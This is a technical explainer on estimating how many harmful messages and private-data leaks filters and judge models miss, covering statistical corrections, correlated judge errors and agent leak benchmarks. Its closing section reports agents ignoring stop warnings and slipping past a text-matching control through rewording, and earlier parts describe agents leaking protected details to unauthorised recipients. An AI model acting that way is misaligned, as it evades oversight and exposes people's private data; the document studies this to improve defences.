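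A third detector helps check for dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease registers, recommends using at least three sources for this reason. The tester first compares the estimates from each pair. With three detectors, every message found belongs to one of seven groups, depending on which detectors found it. A log-linear model uses the seven counts to estimate how many messages all three missed. The model allows any two detectors to overlap more or less than chance would predict, but it assumes this tendency is equally strong among the messages the third detector found and those it missed.

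Adding a third detector to the original two gives these estimates of the total:

| Third detector finds (explicit / coded) | Estimates from the three pairs | Log-linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 5% | 823, 825, 826 | 839 |
| 40% / 60% | 823, 1,092, 1,092 | 1,065 |

In the first row, all three detectors miss the codes, so the pairs give similar but wrong estimates. In the second row, the pairs' estimates differ, which signals a problem, and the combined estimate is much closer to 1,000.

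In simulations of disease reporting, *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* found that even a log-linear model that included every pairwise dependence gave too low an estimate in the most complex case. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, showed that estimates can be seriously biased when one source refers cases to another. A filter does this when it sends moderators most of the messages they read, so the moderators haven't found those messages independently.

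### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A tester can also have a judge model label the messages that the filter passed, but the judge makes mistakes too. Sensitivity is another name for the judge's recall, and specificity is the share of harmless messages it doesn't flag. If p is the true harmful share, the judge flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

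p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% flags 2% of passed items. The corrected share of harmful items is 0.01 / 0.59, or about 1.7%. If the specificity is 98%, the corrected share is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. At 97%, the calculation gives a negative share, which is impossible, so testers usually report zero.

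A sensitivity of 60% is realistic. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

When harm is rare, a small error in the judge's measured specificity can greatly change the corrected miss rate. Of the 99,750 messages that the messaging service passed, 300 are harmful. The same judge would flag 180 of those and about 995 harmless ones. Treating all 1,175 flags as misses would give a miss rate of 85% instead of 60%. The correction recovers the 60% if the tester uses the true specificity of 99%, but a measured value of 98.9% would give 40%, and 99.1% would give 70%. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a point takes about 38,000 labels on harmless messages.

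People can avoid this problem by reading all 1,175 flagged messages and finding the 180 that are harmful. Dividing 180 by the sensitivity, 60%, gives an estimate of 300 missed harmful messages. If the sensitivity was measured on 100 harmful messages, its 95% interval is 50% to 69%, which puts the miss rate between 57% and 64%. But the test messages have to resemble the ones the filter missed.

In published uses of the correction, the estimates have depended heavily on a few labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, so the researchers set any estimate to zero when the model matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs. But with only three errors, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to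 9%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) calculated specificity from only three labels for one collection of films, and three of the four corrected rates for that collection were negative.

The correction can't help when the judge flags nothing, because a flagged share of zero gives a corrected share of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines the automated quality check on an AI agent that takes food orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a person who read them confirmed 23 defects. The check missed them mainly because the developers hadn't connected the judge model's ratings to it. The judge often described such defects in its notes.

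An operator may only want to know whether missed harm is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) calculates the share of items an imperfect judge would flag if missed harm were exactly at that limit. For a limit of 0.5% and the same judge, the share is 1% + 59% × 0.5%, or about 1.3%. To show that missed harm is below the limit, the judge's actual flagged share has to be convincingly below 1.3%, after allowing for uncertainty in its error rates.

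### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't use the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The judge labels all the passed items, people label a small random sample of them, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error in the sample:

estimate = judge's share on all items − (judge's share in sample − human share in sample)

For example, suppose the judge flags 2% of all passed items. In the sample, it flags 1.8% and people find that 1.5% are harmful, so it overstates the share by 0.3 points. Subtracting this from 2% gives an estimate of 1.7%. This is higher than the human figure of 1.5% because the judge flagged a smaller share of the sample than of all passed items.

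A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (judge's share on all items − judge's share in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The tester chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Applying their formulas to the messaging service, with 2,000 human labels and a true harmful share of 0.3%, gives these approximate 95% margins in percentage points:

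| Method | Judge with 60% sensitivity, 99% specificity | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.24 | ±0.24 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.76 | ±0.17 |
| PPI | ±0.46 | ±0.16 |
| PPI++ | ±0.23 | ±0.14 |

The weaker judge is nearly useless here because most of its flags are false alarms, and two of the methods do worse with it than they would by ignoring it. With the better judge, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from nearly three times as many human labels alone.

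*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen correction. It compared the correction with a direct estimate from the same number of human labels, using seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. The direct estimate was more precise for all seven. On an easier benchmark, the correction was more precise even with the small model GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

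Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because, unlike PPI, it works when harmful items are more common in the labelled set than in real traffic, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. If a tester reused a labelled set that was half harmful, the weaker judge would flag 30.5% of it and people would flag 50%. PPI would add this 19.5-point difference to the 1.2% of passed messages that the judge flags, giving an estimate of about 21% instead of 0.3%.

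The choice therefore depends mainly on where the human labels come from. PPI++ is better when humans have labeled a fresh random sample of passed messages. Rogan–Gladen can reuse old labels, but only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new messages, which is unlikely when people have changed their wording.

### Judges that share the filter's blind spots

A judge built on the same language model as the filter, or trained on the same labelled examples, will tend to miss the same harmful messages. Its sensitivity is then lower on the harmful messages that the filter missed than on harmful messages in general.

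Suppose a judge catches 80% of explicit messages and 10% of coded ones. In the tester's labelled set, 90% of the harmful messages are explicit, so the judge's measured sensitivity is 73%. But 70% of the 300 harmful messages that the filter missed are coded, so the judge catches only 93 of them, or 31%. Dividing 93 by 0.73 to correct for sensitivity gives an estimate of about 127 misses instead of 300, and a miss rate of 39% instead of 60%. With PPI, if the judge misses the same kinds of messages as the filter, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, as long as the human labels are right.

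A judge's error rates can vary a lot even between similar tasks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to the same biology questions. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

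Using a judge from a different company reduces the overlap in errors only slightly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often, and more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes.

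Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in judges that choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Adding more judges doesn't help much when errors overlap. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

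n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The errors of ten weaker open models and prompts had a correlation of 0.21, so together they were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were least correlated between strong and weak models, with an average of 0.07.

Some of this correlation may come from wrong reference labels rather than shared blind spots. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is counted as making the same mistake. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on 4% of items, the correlation would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed their results, but tested this on the weaker judges, whose own mistakes were much more common. For guard models, *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a substantial share of apparent errors came from ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. *Decision Models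 vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, but could not determine whether shared training or disagreement among the human raters explained this.

None of these studies measured whether judges miss the same coded messages as a filter. A tester can measure this by taking harmful messages that people found in a random sample, keeping those the filter missed, and counting how many the judge catches.

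### Annotators who don't know the code

All these corrections treat human labels as correct. An annotator who doesn't know a code will label a coded message harmless, so the tester doesn't count it as a miss. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) points out that even researchers may not know that a dog whistle exists unless they belong to the group that uses it.

If 150 of the 300 messages the filter missed are coded, and annotators recognise a fifth of the coded ones, they will count 180 misses instead of 300. The measured miss rate is then 180 / 380, or 47%, instead of 60%. PPI has the same problem, and would even count a judge's correct flags on coded messages as false alarms.

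High agreement between annotators can hide shared misses, because people who all lack the same knowledge will agree that a coded message is harmless. Disagreement can be more informative. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently read 80 of the food-ordering conversations. They agreed on 90%, but the first reported defects in 15 and the second in 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one annotator found a genuine defect that the other missed. The second annotator therefore caught only a little over half of what the first found, and both may have missed further defects.

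Majority voting can discard the knowledge a tester needs. Suppose each of three annotators has an independent 20% chance of recognising a code. At least two of them will recognise it only about 10% of the time, so the majority does worse than a single annotator. At least one will recognise it 49% of the time. A tester can instead ask anyone who flags a message to explain why, and have someone who knows the group check the explanation.

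Annotators' attitudes can affect their labels too. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that inexperienced annotators who saw a group as competent were more sensitive to hate speech against that group and disagreed less about whether speech was hateful. The researchers expected experts to pay more attention to the groups that hate speech usually targets.

Personal experience may also help annotators judge harm. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) uses posts that seem like ordinary policy concerns or cultural commentary, but that someone from the targeted group would plausibly read differently. Annotators rate how harmful each post is, explain their rating in at least 50 words, and say how relevant their identity or experience felt. The researchers chose posts for which annotators' background should matter most, so any effect they measure will probably be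 larger than in ordinary traffic.

A tester can measure how well annotators know the codes by secretly mixing messages that contain known codes into their work. If the annotators recognise 30 of 50 planted messages, their sensitivity to those codes is about 60%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 72%. The tester can then correct the human labels in the same way as a judge's, but planted messages can test only the codes that the tester already knows. Ge and colleagues' method also allows for mistakes in both the voluntary tests and the random sample, provided that the error rates are known.

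## Agents that reword secrets, names and other identifiers

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search, email or a calendar. Agents often handle private records and seldom copy them word for word. Some filters check agents' messages for sensitive identifiers, which are names, numbers, credentials or descriptive details that reveal a protected person or secret. These filters have the same difficulty with rewording as filters for insults and threats.

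Sometimes an agent passes on a protected detail in different words. Suppose a clinic's records show that Maria Keller has diabetes, and the agent booking her taxi tells the driver that she may need to stop to check her blood sugar. The driver can work out that she has diabetes even though the agent never used the word.

In other cases, an agent asked to remove identifying details leaves enough to identify the person. It might replace "Maria Keller" with "a patient" but still say that she is the only vet on a small island.

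### What counts as a leak

A leak happens when a protected detail, or enough information to work it out, reaches someone who isn't allowed to have it. An exact match is text identical to the protected detail, usually after normalising capitals, spaces and punctuation. A semantic match conveys the same detail in different words. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the example of a password that contains the date 2000-04-01. A model could reveal much of it by writing that the owner likes to combine her birth year with a spring date.

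Whether a message is a leak can depend on who receives it. Telling the taxi driver about Maria Keller's diabetes may be a leak, while telling her doctor is not. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 tasks, varying the number of agents and how they were connected. The share of tasks with at least one leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the share in which a protected detail reached an added agent rose from zero with no added agents to as much as 52.2%. A filter that checks messages without information about their recipients can't measure this increase.

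Some cases are hard to classify even when the recipient is known. Ogundoyin and Ikram had a model make protected details vaguer, and a judge model still counted "pending legal matter" as a leak of "pending harassment lawsuit". The judge also counted denials such as "no criminal history". Agents also sometimes pass on wrong values. Across eight software frameworks for running agents, only 48% of the values the researchers could check matched the record. A tester needs to decide before labelling starts whether vague, negated and incorrect details count as leaks.

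### AgentLeak's three tiers

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, wrote 1,000 tasks set in healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical task comes with 29 private fields, only 3 of which the agents need to share. The researchers count any other field that appears in a message as a leak, even if the recipient is another agent in the same system. They ran the tasks with five language models, all from 2024, and searched the messages for leaks in three ways, or tiers:

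- Tier 1 looks for planted markers, which are unique strings that the researchers put in the private data. An agent can only produce one by copying it.
- Tier 2 looks for structured fields, such as social security numbers, card numbers and diagnosis codes, by their format.
- Tier 3 asks a judge model, Qwen-2.5-7B, whether the text reveals a protected detail in any wording.

The researchers compared these methods on 1,000 labelled pieces of text. Judging by the published rates, about half of them contained leaks:

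| Method | Leaks caught | Leaks missed | False alarms on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | 8.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Markers and structured fields | 18.0% | 82.0% | 0.2% |
| Judge alone | 92.6% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| All three tiers | 93.4% | 6.6% | 4.8% |

Pattern matching missed more than four-fifths of the leaks because the agents had reworded them. For example, one agent wrote that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnosis code, and another wrote that a balance exceeded $50,000 instead of giving the exact amount.

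The agents probably weren't trying to hide anything. Messages between agents leaked about as often in runs with no simulated attack (69.3%) as in runs with one (66.3% to 70.6%). An agent can produce wording that a pattern won't match just by summarising a record for another agent.

With about 500 leaks in the test set, the judge's 7.4% miss rate has a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 10%. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper also gives a miss rate of 7.4% for a set of exactly 100 leaks, where only whole percentages are possible. It reports that adding tiers to the judge reduced false alarms from 6.2% to 4.8%, which can't happen if a flag from any tier counts. The large gap between pattern matching and the judge is much better supported than the exact rates.

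The 92% miss rate for markers partly reflects how the researchers designed the test. They protected explicit markers, realistic fake numbers, and facts in ordinary language. If more of the protected values had been markers, tier 1 would probably have caught a larger share of the leaks.

The judge decides whether a passage reveals something sensitive without seeing the protected values, so it could count an invented account number as a leak. An expert read 100 of the leaks that the system had detected and confirmed 94. This is evidence of high precision, but the review did not measure how many leaks the system missed.

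### Correcting the leak rates

El Yagoubi and colleagues describe their leak rates as lower bounds because the judge misses some leaks. But the judge also raises false alarms, and when leaks are uncommon these can outnumber the misses. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts a judge's flagged share for both kinds of error, shows the difference. The following figures use the error rates of the full system and assume that they apply to whole runs:

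| What the system checked | Share flagged | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents, all models | 68.8% | 72% |
| Final answers, all models | 27.2% | 25% |
| Final answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | Below zero |

False alarms alone could account for all the leaks in Claude's final answers. The true overestimate may be larger, because the researchers measured the error rates on short passages and a run can contain many passages, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

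The benchmark's best-known result also uses the wrong denominator. In 41.7% of runs, the agents leaked something in their messages or shared memory but gave a clean final answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that checking only final answers misses 41.7% of violations, but their denominator includes runs with no leak. Agents leaked somewhere in 68.9% of runs, so an audit of final answers would miss 41.7 / 68.9, or about 61%, of the runs with leaks.

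How serious those leaks are depends on who can read the internal messages. A diagnosis that one agent sends to another may end up in a log that many employees can open, or nobody may ever see it.

### When the prompt asks for the exact text

In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that exact matching missed far fewer leaks. They sent agents prompts designed to extract private records, then had people label 200 of the outputs. Of the 100 outputs that contained a leak, exact matching missed 12, or 12% (95% interval 7% to 20%).

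The prompts probably explain much of the difference from AgentLeak. Many included requests for the private content "verbatim" or as raw data, which encourages copying, while the agents in AgentLeak mostly retold information as part of their work. The 12 missed leaks also appear to have been partial. Exact matching caught all 88 outputs that revealed everything.

The mix of exact and reworded leaks therefore depends on how the tester provokes them. When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit requests for private content from prompts to one type of agent, the leak rate measured by exact matching fell to between 0% and 6.7%. Agents that no longer have a reason to copy text may reword more of what they leak, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

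### Which details a sanitiser misses

A sanitiser is a program that finds protected details in a message and replaces or rewords them before anyone receives it. Ogundoyin and Ikram built one called RECONS, which first searches for sensitive details using patterns, models that recognise names and other entities, and a judge model. It then checks whether the recipient may see each detail. If not, it substitutes a false name or number, or rewrites the sentence.

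The detector's success depended heavily on the kind of detail. The middle column shows what the patterns and entity models caught before the researchers tuned them. The last column shows how often details still reached an unauthorised recipient in the final test of the whole system:

| Kind of detail | Caught without the judge | Still leaked at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses | 85.0% | 17.6% |
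| Formatted values, such as account numbers | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Details that are sensitive because of their meaning | 36.0% | 55.7% |

The last row covers details with no standard format, such as diagnoses, legal strategies and internal assessments. Agents may also be especially likely to pass these on. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, structured details such as phone numbers and dates of birth reached added agents in at most 3.7% of cases, compared with 36.4% for internal notes and 63.6% for criminal history. If other models behave similarly, a recall figure averaged over all protected details would overstate the share of actual leaks the filter catches.

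RECONS reduced the share of protected details that reached someone unauthorised from 96.7% to 29.25%. The detector had never flagged 95.5% of the 10,116 details that still got through, so better rewriting would not have helped with those. Deleting every detected detail, regardless of the recipient, gave almost the same leak rate (28.3%) but kept only 20.5% of the details that recipients were allowed to see, compared with 94.1% for RECONS. That last comparison is less certain because nearly all of the difference comes from 10 tasks.

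In a small test, the judge recognised 39 of 40 leaks, including some that the patterns had missed. This was a poor guide to the final result, in which more than half of the details that depended on meaning still leaked. The 40 examples weren't a random sample, and the sanitiser doesn't run its judge on some types of message, including the instructions that agents send to tools, where leaks were most common.

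The judge also needed a new threshold. AgentLeak counts a passage as a leak if the judge scores it at 0.72 or higher. Ogundoyin and Ikram used a different judge model, Mistral-Small-24B, and had people label 299 passages that exact matching couldn't settle. At 0.72, the new judge missed 6 of the 32 leaks (19%, interval 9% to 35%). At 0.50, it missed 2 (6%, interval 2% to 20%) without raising more false alarms. The intervals are wide because there were so few leaks. The 6% figure is probably slightly too low because the researchers chose the threshold using the same 32 leaks.

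A judge model can't replace exact matching. RECONS originally accepted a rewritten sentence if the judge found no leak in it, but some accepted sentences still contained the protected detail word for word. After the researchers added an exact-match check, the number of processed messages flagged in their evaluation fell from 67 to 7. Exact matching takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to leave it out.

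Ogundoyin and Ikram used the same judge model in the sanitiser and in the evaluation. Both would miss any wording that the judge fails to recognise, so more than 29.25% of the details may have leaked.

### Emails that had already passed a check

In *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, Cai, Huang and Hou (2026) tested agents that read private notes and messages before writing an email. They counted a leak when the email stated a protected fact, closely paraphrased it or strongly implied it. Each of the 149 tasks had two versions, one with a normal request and one with a request that pressed for exact values, raw records or evidence.

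In the baseline system, a checker model read each draft and sent it back to the agent if it found a leak. In the new system, a small model, Gemma, rewrote the draft before the checker saw it. The table shows how many of the 149 tasks ended in a leak:

| System | Normal requests | Strategic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 17 (11.4%) | 42 (28.2%) |
| Gemma only | 8 (5.4%) | 32 (21.5%) |
| Gemma, then checker | 6 (4.0%) | 28 (18.8%) |

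Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement for normal requests. For strategic requests, the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the 28 leaking tasks were also among the 42, which the paper doesn't report. McNemar's test would give strong evidence of an improvement if all 28 were, but weak evidence if the overlap were as small as possible.

These percentages are close to false omission rates. The checker's miss rate also depends on how many leaking drafts it stopped. In the baseline system, normal requests led to an average of 0.12 repairs per task, or about 18 in all. Even if every repaired draft had contained a leak, the checker would have caught about 18 leaking drafts and missed 17, a miss rate of nearly 50%.

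Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, the rewriting model, the same drafts with either a general request to remove private information or a detailed list of what to keep, what to make vaguer and what not to add. For strategic requests, the detailed list reduced the number of leaking emails from 48 to 22. They didn't measure how useful these rewrites were, but in the full system, the share of normal requests that produced a usable email rose from 85.2% to 92.6%.

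The DeepSeek model that served as the checker also produced all these counts, using a different prompt. It is likely to miss some of the same implied leaks in both roles, which would make every system with a checker look better than it is. Cai and colleagues looked at some emails themselves to catch obvious mistakes, but did no systematic human labelling.

### Removing identifying details

In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested ways to remove private information from text before sending it to another company's language model. They wrote templates and filled them with invented details, so they knew every identifier the software was supposed to remove.

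In 500 texts with ordinary personal information, software that combined patterns with entity recognition left 7.0% of the identifiers in place. It removed every email address, phone number and social security number, but missed 6.0% of postal addresses, 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisations' names. The software originally missed 79.8% of employee numbers, but missed none after the researchers added a pattern for the numbers' format. Adding a pattern only works for identifiers that have a format.

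Another 200 texts identified people without naming them, as in "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor". For these, the researchers measured exact matches and also asked a small judge model, Llama 3.2 3B, whether 20 of the texts still identified the same person or organisation:

| Treatment | Descriptions left word for word | Still identifiable, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
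| None | 100% | 19 of 20 |
| Redaction | 11.4% | 19 of 20 |
| Redaction, then rewording by a language model | 16.4% | 20 of 20 |

Redaction removed almost 90% of the identifying descriptions when measured by exact matches, but it made no difference according to the judge. Agyemang and colleagues conclude that rewriting can remove words but can't remove their meaning without making the text useless.

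The sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval is 76% to 99% for 19 of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 of 20. The texts also came from only 21 templates, so real prompts could give quite different results.

The judge is a bigger problem. It labelled one of the 20 original, unredacted texts as not identifying its subject, so either the judge or the text was faulty. The judge may also accept redacted texts as identifying too readily, because it was given the original identifying description along with them. One reworded text described the executive as "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor". A colleague might recognise this person, but a stranger would have thousands of candidates. The researchers could have checked for this by including texts about other people and counting how often the judge wrongly accepted them.

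The result is therefore good evidence that exact matching greatly overstates how well redaction hides people described by their roles and relationships, but much weaker evidence that outsiders could identify 95% of these people.

### From identifiers to whole documents

People who publish court judgments, or medical records for research, have long had to measure how well they remove identifying details. They traditionally report recall for each type of identifier and give it more weight than precision, because a missed name can expose a patient, while an unnecessary deletion only makes the text less useful.

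They also distinguish direct identifiers, such as a full name, from quasi-identifiers, such as an occupation, a town or a date, which identify someone only in combination. The main US health privacy rule, HIPAA, reflects both. Under one of its two methods for de-identifying a record, the publisher must remove 18 types of identifier and have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient.

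Recall per identifier can make a system seem safer than it is, because one missed identifier may be enough to expose a document. If a document has n identifiers and the software catches each one independently with probability r, the chance that it misses at least one is:

1 − rⁿ

With a recall of 98% and 20 identifiers per document, about a third of the documents would still contain at least one identifier (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%).

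| Recall per identifier | 5 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 50 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 98% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

To leave no more than 1% of documents with 20 identifiers exposed, recall would have to be about 99.95%.

Misses are rarely independent. If an unusual surname appears 20 times in a document, the software may miss it every time. With 20 identifiers per document, 98% recall means an average of 0.4 misses per document. The share of documents exposed can then range from 2%, if the software misses every identifier in the affected documents, to 40%, if it misses no more than one in any document. Testers can avoid this uncertainty by counting the documents with at least one missed identifier.

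The same calculation applies to the 500 texts in *LLM-Redactor*, which averaged 3.9 identifiers each. If misses were independent, a miss rate of 7.0% per identifier would leave at least one identifier in about a quarter of the texts.

A missed full name usually exposes the person, but a missed date may not. Testers should therefore report separate results for direct identifiers, such as names, and quasi-identifiers, such as dates. They should also ask people who haven't seen the original whether they can work out who the document is about.

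### Planting secrets in several wordings

Invented secrets have an advantage over real harmful messages because the tester knows what all of them are, and so can measure the miss rate of redaction directly. If a tester plants 1,000 identifiers and 70 remain after redaction, the miss rate is 7%. The tester doesn't have to search a huge sample for unknown misses.

Planting secrets with an agent that passes information on shows how many could leak but not how many did. An agent given 1,000 secrets might copy 20 exactly and reword 200 more. Searching for the exact text finds the 20, but someone still has to read the messages, or a sample of them, to find the reworded ones.

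A paired test can measure what the filter would do with each wording. The tester takes the same planted secrets, writes each one into messages in several forms, has people confirm that every version still reveals it, and runs the filter on all of them. Results for 100 secrets might look like this:

| Form | Caught | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copied exactly | 99 | 1% |
| Paraphrased | 80 | 20% |
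| Implied by other details | 35 | 65% |

A test using only exact copies would give a miss rate of 1%. If agents copy 20% of the secrets they leak, paraphrase 60% and imply 20%, the filter's overall miss rate is 0.2% + 12% + 13%, or about 25%. As with hate speech, that mix has to come from a random sample of what the agents wrote.

The test also needs harmless messages on the same subjects, such as recipes that mention blood sugar. If a judge model labels the results, its error rates need to be measured on reworded leaks like those in the test.

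### Fragments that combine across steps

Most methods in earlier sections treat each message as harmful or harmless. That doesn't work well for agents, because several messages that are harmless on their own can add up to a leak.

Suppose an agent is handling the case of a patient in a town of 20,000 adults. One message mentions that the patient is a nurse, which narrows the possibilities to about 200 people. Another mentions twins, which fits 1 in 50 of them, or 4 people. A third mentions the quarter of town where the patient lives, which leaves one person, assuming the three details are unrelated. A filter could examine each message separately and correctly find that none of them identifies anyone.

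The same thing can happen within a single message. In one of Cai and colleagues' tasks, Gemma rewrote an email about a student's health, removing some of the explicit medical wording but keeping references to respiratory care, environmental triggers and clearance for activities. The judge decided these clues together still revealed two of the three protected facts.

Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for leaks of this kind across messages and found none. They tested 3,195 pairs of channels, such as an agent's messages and its logs, and 172,949 pairs of agents, to see whether two sources together revealed a detail that neither revealed alone. The judge flagged 528 pairs, but the researchers read and rejected them all. Some contained a wrong value, and in others one agent already had the whole detail.

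This suggests that combined leaks were rare in these tasks, but it doesn't rule them out. The researchers read only the pairs that the judge flagged, so they would have missed any combination that the judge missed. They also didn't test combinations of three or more sources, and the very large number of pairs came from only 485 tasks. They cite an earlier study by Patil and colleagues in which someone who collected harmless answers from several agents could work out facts that no single agent had stated. Prompting the agents in that study to reason step by step prevented only 31% to 39% of these reconstructions.

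To include combined leaks, a tester can gather everything one recipient received during a task and judge whether, taken together, it reveals the secret. The miss rate is then the share of leaking tasks in which the filter flagged nothing, rather than the share of leaking messages it passed. The tester makes fewer judgments, but each takes much longer, and the tester has to decide how far back a recipient's memory goes.

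### Agents that adapt to the filter

People also change their wording in response to a filter, but an agent can do so within a single task. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* reports that in tests by the AI security lab Irregular, agents with limited safeguards got past a text-matching control in 107 of 120 runs. A filter may therefore miss a much larger share of messages from an agent that can see which ones are blocked than of messages in a fixed test set.

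This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade the filter. Many systems, including the one that Cai and colleagues tested, send a rejected draft back for rewriting and release the first version that passes. If the rewriting doesn't remove the leak, the system keeps producing new wordings until the checker misses the leak or the attempts run out. Suppose the checker has an independent 10% chance of missing the leak in each draft, and the system allows four drafts. The chance that a leaking email gets through is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

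The actual figure could be lower, because a checker that catches a leak in one draft will often catch it in the next. It could also be higher, because the checker's feedback shows the rewriting model which wording to change. Testers can measure it by running the agent and the filter together on complete tasks, with the same feedback and number of attempts as in normal use, and counting how many tasks end in a leak. They need to repeat the test whenever the agent or the filter changes, since a new agent may word things differently.
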